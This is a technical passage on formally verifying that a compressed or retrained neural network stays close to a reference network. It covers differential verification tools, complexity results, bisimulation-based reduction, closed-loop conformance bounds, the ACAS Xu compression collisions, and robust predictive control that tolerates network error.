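With plain intervals, N lies between −0.59 and 0.61 and R between −0.6 and 0.6. Subtracting these ranges includes the case where N is at its highest and R is at its lowest, which never happens for the same x.

Linear bounds do better. They replace ReLU(x) with 0.5x + 0.25, which is off by at most 0.25 in either direction, and treat ReLU(−x) similarly. Each network then becomes −0.6x plus a constant and some error terms, and the −0.6x cancels in the subtraction. But the verifier treats the errors from the four units, two in each network, as unrelated, so in the worst case they add up to 0.6.

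Differential verification computes bounds on the difference at every layer. Here the units of N and R have the same incoming weights, so the difference between matching units is exactly zero. In the output layer, only the differences between the weights remain:

N(x) − R(x) = 0.01·ReLU(x) + 0.01·ReLU(−x).

Each unit's value is between 0 and 1, so the total is between 0 and 0.02. The bound is still twice the true maximum because it allows both units to equal 1 at the same time.

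In deeper networks, matching units usually have slightly different values, say p in one network and q in the other. If the next weights are w and v, then

wp − vq = w(p − q) + (w − v)q.

The first term carries the existing difference forward, and the second adds the effect of the changed weight. Both are small when the copy is close to the original. A ReLU never enlarges the difference, since ReLU(p) − ReLU(q) lies between 0 and p − q.

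*ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) introduced an early tool of this kind. *NeuroDiff* (2020) described a successor that used finer approximations of the ReLU step and completed 53 more of 142 ACAS Xu tasks at ε = 0.01. VeryDiff, a tool by Teuber and colleagues, uses zonotopes, which describe a set of values as a centre plus multiples of unknown numbers between −1 and 1. It carries three zonotopes through the layers, one for each network and one for the difference between them. At each pair of matching ReLU units, it checks whether each unit is always on, always off or able to switch. In six of the nine combinations, it needs no new approximation for the difference.

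The advantage depends on the two networks having similar weights. Teuber and colleagues note that it may shrink as the weights become less similar. If a new network is trained from scratch to imitate the old one, its units have no natural counterparts in the old network, and the differences between weights may be as large as the weights themselves.

### Why matching decisions are harder to prove

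To prove Top-1 equivalence, VeryDiff checks each pair of actions k and j to see whether g can score j above k when f scores k highest. It solves a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, to find the largest possible value of g's score for j minus its score for k. If this maximum is not above zero for any pair, the decisions always match. With five advisories, as in ACAS Xu, this takes up to 20 linear programs for each region.

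Teuber and colleagues expected the bounds on the difference to help here too, but the bounds slowed the tool down. The two-action example shows why. If f ranks left first, we know only that its lead is at least 0. When the lead can change by up to 2ε, g's lead is at least −2ε, so g could rank right first. This holds for any ε above zero. δ-Top-1 equivalence avoids the problem because f starts with a lead of at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

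The linear program uses this lead in place of the exact softmax condition. The two conditions are equivalent when there are two actions, but with more actions the lead condition also admits some states where f's confidence is below δ. With five actions and δ = 0.9, confidence in these states can be as low as 69 per cent, according to the formula in the 2024 preprint of *Revisiting Differential Verification*. The proof is still valid, but it has to cover more states than the property requires.

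### Splitting the region

If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, VeryDiff cuts the input region in half and tries to prove it on each half. For the pole, one cut at zero is again enough, and it lowers the bound on the difference from 0.02 to the true maximum of 0.01. The cut also makes the linear bounds for the separate networks exact. Plain intervals gain much less, and would need 120 equal pieces just to reach 0.02.

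With several inputs, VeryDiff estimates how strongly each one affects the output bounds, both directly and through the units that can switch, and cuts the region along the input with the largest estimated effect. It also tests the centre of each region and the point where the bounds suggest the largest violation, to see whether either is a real counterexample. Cutting only along the inputs does not guarantee an answer in every case. Other tools split on whether a chosen unit is on or off, which leaves finitely many cases.

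There may be a great many cases, though, since a network with 300 ReLU units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, even if most never occur. To show that two networks are not equivalent, it is enough to name a combination that contains a counterexample. Both networks are linear within that combination, so a linear program can find the counterexample quickly. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) used this idea to repair an earlier proof about verifying single networks. Nobody knows an equally short way to confirm every true equivalence. Problems whose "no" answers have short proofs that can be checked quickly belong to the class coNP, and the hardest of them are called coNP-complete.

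| Question about two ReLU networks | Known complexity |
|---|---|
| Exactly equal, one hidden layer | Polynomial time |
| Exactly equal, any fixed number of hidden layers from two up | coNP-complete |
| ε-equivalent | coNP-complete |
| Top-1 equivalent | coNP-complete |
| δ-Top-1 equivalent | At least as hard as any problem in coNP |

The results for exact equality come from *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025). Teuber, Büning and colleagues (2021) proved the result for ε-equivalence in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, and the last two results are in *Revisiting Differential Verification*. With one hidden layer, each unit bends the function along one line or flat surface, and only units that bend it in the same place can cancel. With a second layer, the position of a bend depends on which earlier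 units are on. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) argues that the problem probably stays hard even without specially chosen weights.

These results suggest that no tool will be fast on every pair of networks. They concern the worst case, though, and checking a lightly pruned copy against the original may be much easier.

### Merging equivalent units

Some copies are equivalent by construction. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) applies bisimulation to the units in a network, treating layers as time steps. Two units in the same layer may share a group if they have the same activation function, the same bias (the constant added to the weighted sum) and the same total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer.

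In Prabhakar's example, two units in one layer always have the same value v, so they form a group. They connect to one unit in the next layer with weights 1 and 3, and to another with weights 2 and 2. Both of those units receive 4v, so they can also form a group. The reduced network has one unit for each group, with a single connection of weight 4 between them, and its output is exactly the same as the original network's.

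Prabhakar's algorithm finds the smallest network that this relation allows by starting with large groups and splitting them until all the totals agree, much like the algorithm for finite transition systems. Checking a proposed grouping takes time proportional to the number of connections. Comparing weights instead of outputs makes this check fast but causes the algorithm to miss some equalities. For example, the network R computes the straight line −0.6x, which needs no ReLU, but its two units can never merge because their incoming weights differ.

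Trained weights rarely agree exactly, so Prabhakar also allows biases and totals within a group to differ by a small tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.2, units with incoming weights of 0.8 and 1.0 can merge, and the merged unit may keep either weight. With a tolerance, there may no longer be a single best grouping. If a third unit has a weight of 1.2, the unit with weight 1.0 can merge with either of the others, but all three cannot merge.

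Prabhakar bounds the resulting output error by a formula that grows like (2a)ᵏ. Here k is the number of layers after the input and, for ReLU networks, a is the number of units in the widest layer times the largest weight. The printed theorem has (2/a)ᵏ, but its proof gives (2a)ᵏ. The proof also assumes that a zero input gives zero in every layer, so it needs a correction for networks with biases. Even without that correction, the bound is too loose for deep networks. With seven layers, 50 units per layer and a largest weight of 1, a tolerance of 0.001 gives an error bound of about a billion. It makes more sense to use approximate merging to produce a smaller network, and then find ε with a joined network or differential verification.

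### Results on trained networks

Teuber and colleagues tested VeryDiff on ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, and on networks that classify handwritten digits. In both cases the second network was a pruned copy, sometimes with further training. For the digits, the input regions were small changes to a whole image or changes to selected pixels. These are the results for ε-equivalence:

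| Tool | ACAS Xu: proved | ACAS Xu: refuted | Digits: proved | Digits: refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |

NNEquiv is an earlier equivalence checker, while α,β-CROWN and Marabou are general verifiers. VeryDiff proved the most equivalences, but α,β-CROWN was better at finding counterexamples for the digit networks. On ACAS Xu queries that both tools solved, VeryDiff was typically 15 times faster than α,β-CROWN and 141 times faster than Marabou. These comparisons used older versions. α,β-CROWN has continued to improve and won the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe.

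Teuber and colleagues tested δ-Top-1 equivalence on networks that classify particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where strict time limits make pruned networks attractive. The input regions were boxes measured in standard deviations of the data, so they covered much more than the surroundings of a single example. VeryDiff proved 77 queries and α,β-CROWN proved 18. On the queries both solved, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times as fast. For three networks, the guarantees have little practical value because both tools succeeded only at a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁷, which excludes every input where the reference is even slightly unsure.

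An ε bound can also transfer a safety property from one network to another. Xiang and Shao replaced 27 ACAS Xu networks with copies that had two hidden layers of ten units. To prove a safety property of each original, they checked its copy against an unsafe set enlarged by ε. This reverses the usual direction but uses the same argument. The method proved the property for 18 of the 27 networks. Of the other nine originals, three were unsafe, and for the remaining six the error bound, between 0.037 and 0.184, was too large.

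Checking the small networks took 13 seconds in total, compared with 2,238 seconds for the originals. But the nine failures included most of the slow cases, and verifying those nine originals directly would bring the total to about 1,805 seconds, only a fifth less. Xiang and Shao also don't report the time needed to compute ε, which requires analysing a joined network that contains the full original.

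### Reusing a proof instead of proving equivalence

*MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) instead proves the original safety property for the compressed network, using the old proof as a guide. The solver tries combinations of on and off units and shows that each one is incompatible with a violation of the property. It then reduces each contradiction to the smallest set of units that still causes it. For example, if having one unit off already rules out a violation, the states of the other units don't matter. For the compressed network, the solver first checks whether the old contradictions still hold and searches again only where they fail. The result is a deterministic proof of the property, even if the two networks are far from equivalent.

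Li and Li tried this on quantised versions of the 45 ACAS Xu networks with two safety properties. In 94 per cent of the cases they analysed, at least 95 per cent of the old contradictions still held. Verification was 14.1 times faster on average than running their own solver from scratch. They also pruned a fifth of the connections from eight small digit-recognition networks, the largest of which had either 12 hidden layers of 15 units or two of 100. Verification of these was 9.2 times faster on average, but fewer of the old contradictions held, and three cases became much slower. They concede that overall performance may be unsatisfactory and attribute this mainly to the basic linear-programming solver they chose.

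This may suit a manufacturer better than an equivalence proof if the copy is meant to improve on the reference network, because improvements don't count as errors. But it requires a property already proved for the reference. An ε bound doesn't depend on a particular property, so engineers can reuse it when they prove new properties of the reference.

### Guarantees for most inputs

All the guarantees so far are deterministic, meaning they cover every input in the region. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) gives a probabilistic guarantee. It bounds the probability that the two outputs differ by at most ε when the input is drawn from a stated distribution, such as a uniform one over a box. The method uses differential verification to find linear bounds on the difference, then applies Bernstein's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity with a known variance is far from its average.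 To compare a pruned network with its original, it puts zeros where the missing units were.

Their one-dimensional example shows how much the guarantee can understate the share of inputs that meet the requirement. The input x is uniform between −1 and 1, the difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and ε is 0.5. The upper bound never exceeds 0.43, and the lower bound falls below −0.5 only when x is less than about −0.556, so at least 77.8 per cent of inputs meet the requirement. Bernstein's inequality guarantees only 23.6 per cent, and Hoeffding's inequality, which does not use the variance, guarantees 13.9 per cent.

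Li, Song and Li pruned image classifiers with five layers of 2,048 units by 1 to 15 per cent, let 30 pixels vary, and measured how far those pixels could change before the guarantee of agreement failed. Requiring agreement on 99.99 per cent of inputs instead of all of them increased this range by 9 to 20 per cent. Their baseline was NeuroDiff's worst-case bounds, so the increase might be smaller against a newer deterministic tool.

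For a controller, that gain is small compared with the loss of certainty. If the inputs followed the assumed distribution, a controller making ten decisions a second could exceed ε about once every 17 minutes and still meet the 99.99 per cent guarantee. But in a control loop each state depends on the one before, so the inputs are not independent random draws, and the plant may settle in the small part of the region where the networks disagree.

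### One decision within one region

The deterministic proofs have limits too. They treat the networks as functions on real numbers, so rounding error must be accounted for separately. They also compare the networks for only one decision, when both read the same x. After that, their inputs may differ, and the closed loop determines whether the difference shrinks or grows.

The input region matters just as much, because the proof holds only inside it. A proof for small changes to one image of a digit doesn't cover the next image, and a camera on a moving robot produces a new image at every step. Covering the whole operating range is more realistic for controllers with a few numerical inputs. For the pole, an error bound that held only between −0.5 and 0.5 wouldn't apply to the network's first action when the pole starts at 0.9.

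## What small disagreements do inside a feedback loop

Two controllers that start in the same state may read different states after the first step. Suppose a network's command is always within 0.05 of the reference command −0.6x, and each controller balances a pole that starts at a lean of 1. The reference pushes with −0.6, which moves its pole to 0.5. The network may push with −0.55, which moves its pole to 0.55. At the second step, the reference reads 0.5 and pushes with −0.3, while the network reads 0.55 and may push with anything within 0.05 of −0.33, from −0.38 to −0.28. The two commands can now differ by 0.08, even though the controllers never differ by more than 0.05 on the same input.

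To follow the two loops further, we need to know how much the commands can differ when the inputs differ.

### Agreement on different inputs

Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar (2024), in *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, define a form of agreement for this purpose. Two controllers K₁ and K₂ are (L, ε)-conformant on a region of states if

‖K₁(x₁) − K₂(x₂)‖ ≤ L‖x₁ − x₂‖ + ε

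for all x₁ and x₂ in the region. If x₁ = x₂, the first term vanishes and the condition becomes ordinary ε-equivalence.

If one controller has a known Lipschitz constant L, conformance follows from ε-equivalence. The trick is to bring in K₁(x₂), the command that the first controller would give in the second one's state. By the triangle inequality,

‖K₁(x₁) − K₂(x₂)‖ ≤ ‖K₁(x₁) − K₁(x₂)‖ + ‖K₁(x₂) − K₂(x₂)‖ ≤ L‖x₁ − x₂‖ + ε.

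We can use the reference as K₁, since its steepness is usually easier to find than the network's. The pole's reference has L = 0.6, so every network within 0.05 of it is (0.6, 0.05)-conformant with it. For two poles 0.05 apart, this gives 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.08, exactly the difference at the second step above. The trained network N is (0.6, 0.01)-conformant with the reference.

Habeeb and colleagues check the property directly by merging the two networks into one that takes x₁ and x₂ as separate inputs and outputs the input difference δ and the output difference γ. Both differences use the one-norm, the sum of absolute values, which ReLU units can compute exactly because |a − b| = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a). The verifier nnenum then searches for a pair of inputs with γ ≥ Lδ + ε. If no such pair exists, the networks are conformant. This search covers twice as many input dimensions as a check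 that gives both networks the same input, and it includes pairs of states that are far apart, which the two loops may never occupy at the same time.

The purpose of proving conformance is to reuse a safety proof after retraining. In the thesis *Reasoning about Safety of Camera-Based Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Habeeb explains that controllers change as more data becomes available, and that each new version would otherwise need its own proof. With conformance, the old version serves as the reference for the new one.

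### How the gap grows from step to step

Habeeb and colleagues derive a bound for linear plants, x′ = Ax + Bu, where A and B are matrices. The norm of a matrix, ‖A‖, is the largest factor by which it can stretch a list of numbers. For the one-norm, ‖A‖ is the largest column sum of absolute values.

Let eₖ be the gap between the two loops' states after k steps. The plant stretches the old gap by at most ‖A‖. The commands differ by at most Leₖ + ε, and the plant stretches that difference by at most ‖B‖. Together,

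eₖ₊₁ ≤ ‖A‖eₖ + ‖B‖(Leₖ + ε) = g·eₖ + ‖B‖ε, with g = ‖A‖ + ‖B‖L.

Both loops start in the same state, so e₀ = 0. The bound is then ‖B‖ε after one step, ‖B‖ε(1 + g) after two, and ‖B‖ε(1 + g + g²) after three. Adding up this geometric series gives

eₖ ≤ ‖B‖ε(gᵏ − 1)/(g − 1).

If g = 1, the bound is k‖B‖ε. If g is below 1, the gap never exceeds ‖B‖ε/(1 − g). If g is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with k. The new controller is safe for k steps if, throughout those steps, the old one's distance from the unsafe set exceeds the bound and both loops stay in the region where the engineer has checked conformance.

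The term ‖A‖ describes the plant without control, so g can be below 1 only if the plant's trajectories move closer together on their own. Unstable plants such as the pole, which most need a controller, always have g above 1.

### Landing a rocket

Habeeb and colleagues tried the method on a simulated rocket that has to slow down before it reaches the ground. The state is the height p and the downward speed v, and the network chooses the thrust u:

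p′ = p − 0.001v and v′ = v − 0.1u.

The experiment used five networks trained by reinforcement learning, with two to six hidden layers of 100 to 500 units each, and compared every pair for heights from 0 to 60 and speeds from 0 to 40. None of the five had a safety proof, so the experiment tested only the comparison, not a complete transfer of safety from one network to another.

When two networks were not conformant, nnenum usually found a counterexample within seconds. Proving conformance took longer, since the verifier had to rule out every pair of inputs as a counterexample. Proof time increased with the size of the merged network but depended little on L and ε. Habeeb and colleagues also compared eight pairs of much smaller networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. These networks have three inputs and five hidden layers of 20 units, and nnenum settled each pair within a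 second. For one pair, the team put L and ε into the growth bound, but used the rocket's matrices rather than a model of the aircraft.

To see how retraining might affect ε, researchers shifted every weight and bias in a tiny network up or down by a fixed amount. With L = 1, the ε needed for conformance rose steeply as the shifts grew.

The team then ran pairs of rocket controllers from a height of 60 and a speed of 40, and compared the actual gaps with the bound for L = 1 and ε = 2. The rocket has ‖A‖ = 1.001 and ‖B‖ = 0.1, so g = 1.101. A second version of the plant replaces the two ones in A with 0.8, which lowers g to 0.901.

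| Plant | g | Bound after 10 steps | Bound after 100 steps | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | 1.101 | 3.2 | About 30,000 | None |
| Damped version | 0.901 | 1.31 | 2.02 | About 2.02 |

For the rocket, a bound of 30,000 is useless because height and speed add up to only 100 at the start. The descent also lasts much longer than 100 steps. At a constant speed of 40, the rocket takes 1,500 steps to reach the ground, and by then the bound has more than 60 digits.

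The damped version has a useful bound, but it no longer behaves like a rocket. Its height falls from 60 to about 48 in the first step, whatever the thrust, because the plant multiplies height and speed by 0.8 at every step. Habeeb and colleagues chose it to study the case where g is below 1.

The real gaps were always smaller than the bounds, and the difference was larger for the undamped rocket. Habeeb and colleagues acknowledge this and say transferring proofs will need tighter bounds. The checked region is also narrow for this task. In training, the rocket started at speeds between 40 and 55, but the conformance check covered speeds only up to 40, so a rocket that starts at 50 is outside the guarantee from its first step.

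### When feedback cancels the growth

The pole shows where the excess comes from. It has ‖A‖ = 1.1, ‖B‖ = 1 and L = 0.6, so g = 1.7. With ε = 0.05, the norm bound and the earlier contraction bound compare as follows:

| Steps | Norm bound | Contraction bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.097 |
| 10 | 14.3 | 0.0999 |
| 20 | About 2,900 | Just under 0.1 |

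Suppose one pole leans further than the other by e. The plant enlarges this gap to 1.1e, but the reference pushes harder against the larger lean, which reduces the gap by 0.6e and leaves 0.5e. Norms have no sign, so the norm bound adds the two effects and gets 1.7e, as if the controller were helping the pole to fall.

For the same reason, the difference between two commands is a poor predictor of what happens next. Suppose the reference's pole leans by 0.5 and the network's by 0.6. The reference pushes with −0.3, and its pole moves to 0.25. If the network's error is −0.05, it pushes with −0.41, and its pole also moves to 0.25, even though the commands differ by 0.11. If the error is +0.05, the network pushes with −0.31 and its pole moves to 0.35. The commands then differ by only 0.01, but the poles stay 0.1 apart.

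Approximate bisimulation limits the distance between the states of the two loops, but it doesn't require their commands to be equally close. The pole's loops are approximately bisimilar with distance 0.1, even though the commands can differ by 0.11 when the leans differ by 0.1. This example answers an objection from Habeeb and colleagues, who consider approximate bisimulation too strict for neural networks because, in their view, it requires outputs within ε of each other whenever the inputs are within ε.

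The contraction bound avoids the problem by splitting the gap at a different point. Let x be the lean in the reference's loop and y the lean in the network's loop. The calculation first asks where the reference would have taken the network's own pole:

|f(y, N(y)) − f(x, π(x))| ≤ |f(y, N(y)) − f(y, π(y))| + |f(y, π(y)) − f(x, π(x))|.

In the first term on the right, both controllers receive the same input y, so a bound on their disagreement at shared inputs is enough to bound this term. The second term depends only on the reference's loop, which halves the gap between any two states. So if the reference's loop contracts, ε-equivalence is sufficient, and the bound doesn't require a separate constant L for the controller. For a linear plant with a linear reference u = Kx, this replaces the factor ‖A‖ + ‖B‖‖K‖ with ‖A + BK‖, which accounts for cancellation between A and BK.

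With several state variables, the choice of norm matters too. Thrust changes the rocket's speed at once but its height only later. If two rockets have the same speed and different heights, the height gap is just as large after one step, whatever the controllers do. So no linear controller can make ‖A + BK‖ smaller than 1 in the one-norm, even if it eventually brings the two rockets together. A weighted measure of the gap can capture this slower convergence, and the quadratic bisimulation functions of Girard and Pappas are such measures.

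Choosing a better L does not make the norm bound tight enough to be useful. In an experiment on a stable plant with ‖A‖ = 0.5 and ‖B‖ = 0.4, Habeeb and colleagues got the tightest bounds with the smallest possible L. But a smaller L can require a larger ε. For N and the pole's reference, the smallest ε that works is 1.21 − 2L when L is at most 0.6, so it rises from 0.01 to 1.21 as L falls from 0.6 to zero. After 15 steps, the bound with L near zero becomes smaller than the bound with L = 0.6, but both are then around 40, and the safe set is only 2 wide.

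Zenati (2022), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach*, compares the loops directly, requiring the network's loop to stay close to an ideal reference loop while its input varies within a bounded set. The method treats the tracking error between the loops as a dynamical system and bounds its worst case using Lyapunov functions and integral quadratic constraints, which limit how an uncertain component can affect the signals passing through it. It allows for unmodelled dynamics, nonlinearities and time delays in the plant, whereas the growth bound of Habeeb and colleagues assumes that both loops contain the same linear plant. The journal version, *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems* (Zenati, 2026), notes that other methods usually certify that a system stays within bounds, without measuring how far it can depart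 from a reference loop.

### Shrinking a controller

A manufacturer that shrinks a controller faces the same question, because the smaller network must replace the larger one in the feedback loop. Prabhakar had earlier used bisimulation to merge equivalent units within a network. In *Bisimulation-based reduction of neural network controllers*, Gupta and Prabhakar (2025) studied networks that act as controllers.

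Exact merging changes nothing in the loop, but approximate merging leaves an output error, which the feedback may shrink or enlarge. Consider a pole controller with three units:

−0.3·ReLU(x) − 0.3·ReLU(1.02x) + 0.6·ReLU(−x).

The first two units have incoming weights of 1 and 1.02, so they can be merged with a tolerance of 0.02. If the merged unit keeps the weight 1, its outgoing weight is −0.6, and the small network equals the reference −0.6x. The original computes −0.606x on the right, so the output error is at most 0.006 over the safe set. Since the reference's loop halves every gap at each step, the two poles stay within 0.006/(1 − 0.5) = 0.012 of each other. The norm bound for the same pair reaches about 350 after 20 steps.

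Combining Prabhakar's loose error bound with the norm bound would be even worse for a deep network, so an engineer would do better to measure ε on the finished network and use the contraction of the loop.

Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, avoid the question of deviation. Their program shrinks a network only while verifying it, and the result applies to the original network, which stays in service. In their tests, large networks shrank to a fraction of their original number of units, and verification time fell to a similar degree. The method does not help a manufacturer that needs a smaller controller on board.

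### The compressed ACAS Xu tables

The best-known compressed controller is the set of 45 networks that Julian and colleagues trained to replace the ACAS Xu table. The program selects a network according to the previous advisory (five possible values) and the time left until the aircraft are at the same height (nine values). The network takes the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds as input, and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means no turn, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

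An error bound on the scores does not carry through this loop as it does for the pole, because a tiny change in a score can change the advisory. The advisory also determines which network runs next, so one disagreement can put the two systems under different networks a second later. The aircraft's motion does not remove the difference by itself. One second of weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees. Unless later advisories correct it, an aircraft flying at 964 feet per second is then about 1,500 feet to the side of its old course a minute later, which is three times the 500-foot threshold for a near-collision.

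Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues argue that network approximations of this kind cannot be certified for aircraft unless someone verifies them exhaustively, and they propose a closed-loop version of the ACAS Xu benchmark. Bak and Tran attempted such a verification over the full range of speeds and angles. They made assumptions that favour the system:

- The sensors are perfect.
- The drone follows each advisory exactly and immediately, turning at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.
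- Both aircraft fly at constant speed, and the intruder flies straight.
- Every encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range.

A real system would also have to cope with noisy sensors, slow pilots and manoeuvring intruders. Bak and Tran reason that it should at least be safe without these complications. Earlier simulations with noise gave a near-collision probability of about one in 10,000, but they could not show whether the noise or the system was the cause.

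Bak and Tran's backward search divides the collision states into small boxes and computes exactly which states could lead to each box one second later. It then rounds those earlier states to a grid, runs the networks on them, and keeps only the states where the networks give the advisory that leads to the collision. The search repeats these steps until no states are left or it reaches a possible start of an encounter. Such a start may be dangerous only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replay it with the original networks and no rounding. If the replay is safe, they make the grid finer and search again.

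The proof for the full range failed, and the replays confirmed real collisions. Bak and Tran describe four of them in detail, with speeds in feet per second:

| Drone speed | Intruder speed | What happened | Suspected cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The drone began to turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but was too slow to get away | The system's range is too short |
| 114 | 1,100 | The drone was already clear of the intruder's path and turned back into it | None given |
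| 964 | 1,198 | The drone kept turning right in the last seconds and ended 498.5 feet from the intruder | The continued right turn |
| 111 | 390 | After more than two minutes, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision | A jump in one of the input angles |

The second case worries Bak and Tran most, because the collision would not have happened without the system. The usual measure compares the number of near-collisions with and without the system over many simulations. A system can do well on this measure and still cause some collisions.

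In the last case, the intruder passed directly behind the drone. The angle to the intruder then changed from −180 to 180 degrees, which represent the same direction. The network's input jumped from one end of its range to the other, although the aircraft had barely moved relative to each other. Even a network with a small Lipschitz constant can change its output abruptly after a small physical change if its inputs jump.

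Besides their proof for fast drones, Bak and Tran proved safety with the drone fixed at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. This proof took 60.6 seconds, while an earlier method had needed 227 processor hours for a simpler system with smaller networks at the same speeds. Bak and Tran warn that their proofs for the rounded controller do not show that the original one is safe. They suggest building the rounding into the real system, which would then behave like a large lookup table, much like the one the networks replaced. The proofs also check for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so a near-collision could fall between two checks. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

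Bak and Tran never analysed the original table, so the collisions prove that the compressed system is unsafe but leave open whether the table is safe. The title of their paper, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, nevertheless suggests that the compression introduced the fault. In the first case the table may well share the fault, since a table with the same range could not react any earlier. The second and third collisions could come from the table's own advisories or from errors in copying them. Whether the table shares the fault in the fourth case depends largely on how it treats angles near 180 degrees. Boniol and colleagues later found that official ACAS Xu tables violate some of the properties expected of the networks, so the original table may have faults of its own.

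An easy test would be to replay the four encounters with the version of the table used in training. If the table avoids a collision, the networks' departure from it caused the crash. If the table also leads to a collision, even an exact copy would have been unsafe. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) provides simulation code and specific safety properties for the networks in closed loop, which could be used for the networks' side of the comparison.

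## References designed to tolerate the network's error

In the comparisons so far, engineers started with a reference and then had to find out how much error it could tolerate. They can instead start by choosing an output error ε that training can plausibly reach, and design a reference that stays safe even if every command is off by up to ε. Then they train a network and prove that it stays within ε of the reference. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) gave an early version of this method in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*. The network's error is treated as a disturbance, like a gust of wind, that the reference's safety proof already covers.

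### A safety proof with room for error

If a controller's command differs from the pole's reference −0.6x by e, the next lean is

x′ = 0.5x + e.

If |x| ≤ 1, the next lean is at most 0.5 + ε in size, so the pole stays in the safe set as long as ε ≤ 0.5. Approximate bisimulation tolerates much less error, because it bounds the gap between two poles, and that gap includes the effect of earlier errors. With an error of 0.5, the reference's pole would have to stay exactly upright. The new proof follows only the network's pole. At each step, it computes where the reference would move that pole from its current lean, then adds only the error from that step.

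The reference's loop doesn't have to contract. Suppose a reference pushes back with 0.1 times the lean up to a lean of 0.5, and with an extra 0.4 for each unit of lean beyond that. Near the upright position, two poles can drift apart, as they did with the reference −0.1x. But at a lean of 1 the push is 0.3, which reduces the lean to 0.8, so the reference keeps every pole in the safe set under errors of up to 0.2. The network's pole may still wander almost anywhere inside the safe set, which is acceptable if it only has to stay up but would not be for a robot arm that has to follow a path.

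### Predictive control with tightened limits

Model predictive control suits this method because the designer can write the plant's limits directly into the controller. At each step, the controller measures the state and uses a model of the plant to predict the effects of possible input sequences. It searches for the sequence that minimizes an objective, usually the sum of squared distances from the target and squared inputs, while keeping all predicted states and inputs within their limits. It applies only the first input of that sequence, then plans again from the new state at the next step.

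The pole's reference is itself a predictive controller that plans one step ahead. If the cost is x′² + (5/6)u², the best input satisfies 2(1.1x + u) + (5/3)u = 0, which gives u = −0.6x.

A longer plan usually also has to end in a terminal set, a region around the target where a simple backup controller is provably safe. As long as the plant follows the prediction, this condition ensures that the controller always has a valid plan at the next step, because it can use the rest of the old plan and add one step of the backup controller. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility.

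A wrong input can destroy it, because the plant is then no longer where the plan assumed, and the rest of the old plan may cross a limit. Robust predictive control leaves room for this. Let L_u and L_x again be Lipschitz constants of the plant, for the input and for the current state. An input error of at most ε then moves the next state by at most

‖f(x, u + e) − f(x, u)‖ ≤ L_u·ε.

So the loop with the network is the loop with the reference plus a state disturbance of at most L_u·ε per step. After n steps without correction, the plant can be as far from the plan as

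rₙ = L_u·ε·(1 + L_x + … + L_xⁿ⁻¹).

The designer therefore tightens the constraints so that the state predicted n steps ahead stays at least rₙ inside its limits and every planned input stays at least ε inside its limits. If the pole's motor can push no harder than 0.3 and ε is 0.05, the planner can plan a push of at most 0.25.

The required margin grows with each step of the plan. For the pole with ε = 0.05, r₁ is 0.05, r₅ is 0.31 and r₁₀ is 0.80. By the twelfth step the margin exceeds 1, so no valid plan of that length exists. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) applies this form of tightening to a drone that moves up and down, with a 30-step plan and L_x = 1.05. By the 29th step the margins remove 31 per cent of the permitted range of heights and 37 per cent of the range of speeds.

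The formula is pessimistic because it assumes that errors go uncorrected until the plan ends. In tube predictive control, a fixed feedback law steers the plant back towards the planned path, so the planner only has to allow for the error that remains. With −0.6x as the feedback law, the pole stays within 0.1 of its planned path, however long the plan is.

### A certificate from closely spaced training points

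The remaining task is to prove that the network stays within ε of the reference. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen do this through the training data. Let π be the reference and N the network, and let x* be the training point nearest to a state x. Then

‖π(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ‖π(x) − π(x*)‖ + ‖π(x*) − N(x*)‖ + ‖N(x*) − N(x)‖.

The middle term is the error at a training point, which a program can check after training. Call its largest value ε_D. The other two terms measure how much each controller changes between x* and x. If L_π and L_N are the Lipschitz constants of the reference and the network, and no state is further than δ from a training point, then

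‖π(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ε_D + (L_π + L_N)·δ.

To keep this below ε, the training points have to cover the state space with a radius of at most

δ = (ε − ε_D)/(L_π + L_N).

For the pole with ε = 0.05, ε_D = 0.01 and Lipschitz constants of 0.6 and 0.61, δ is 0.033, and 31 evenly spaced training points cover the safe set. The tent-shaped network that was correct at every multiple of 0.1 and wrong in between can't pass, because its slope is too steep for that spacing.

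The engineer fixes L_N, the limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, in advance. The product of the weight matrices' norms and a constant for each layer of units is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Whenever a training step pushes this product above L_N, the program scales down all the matrices. No network verifier is needed afterwards, and the plant and the network's units can be nonlinear and smooth.

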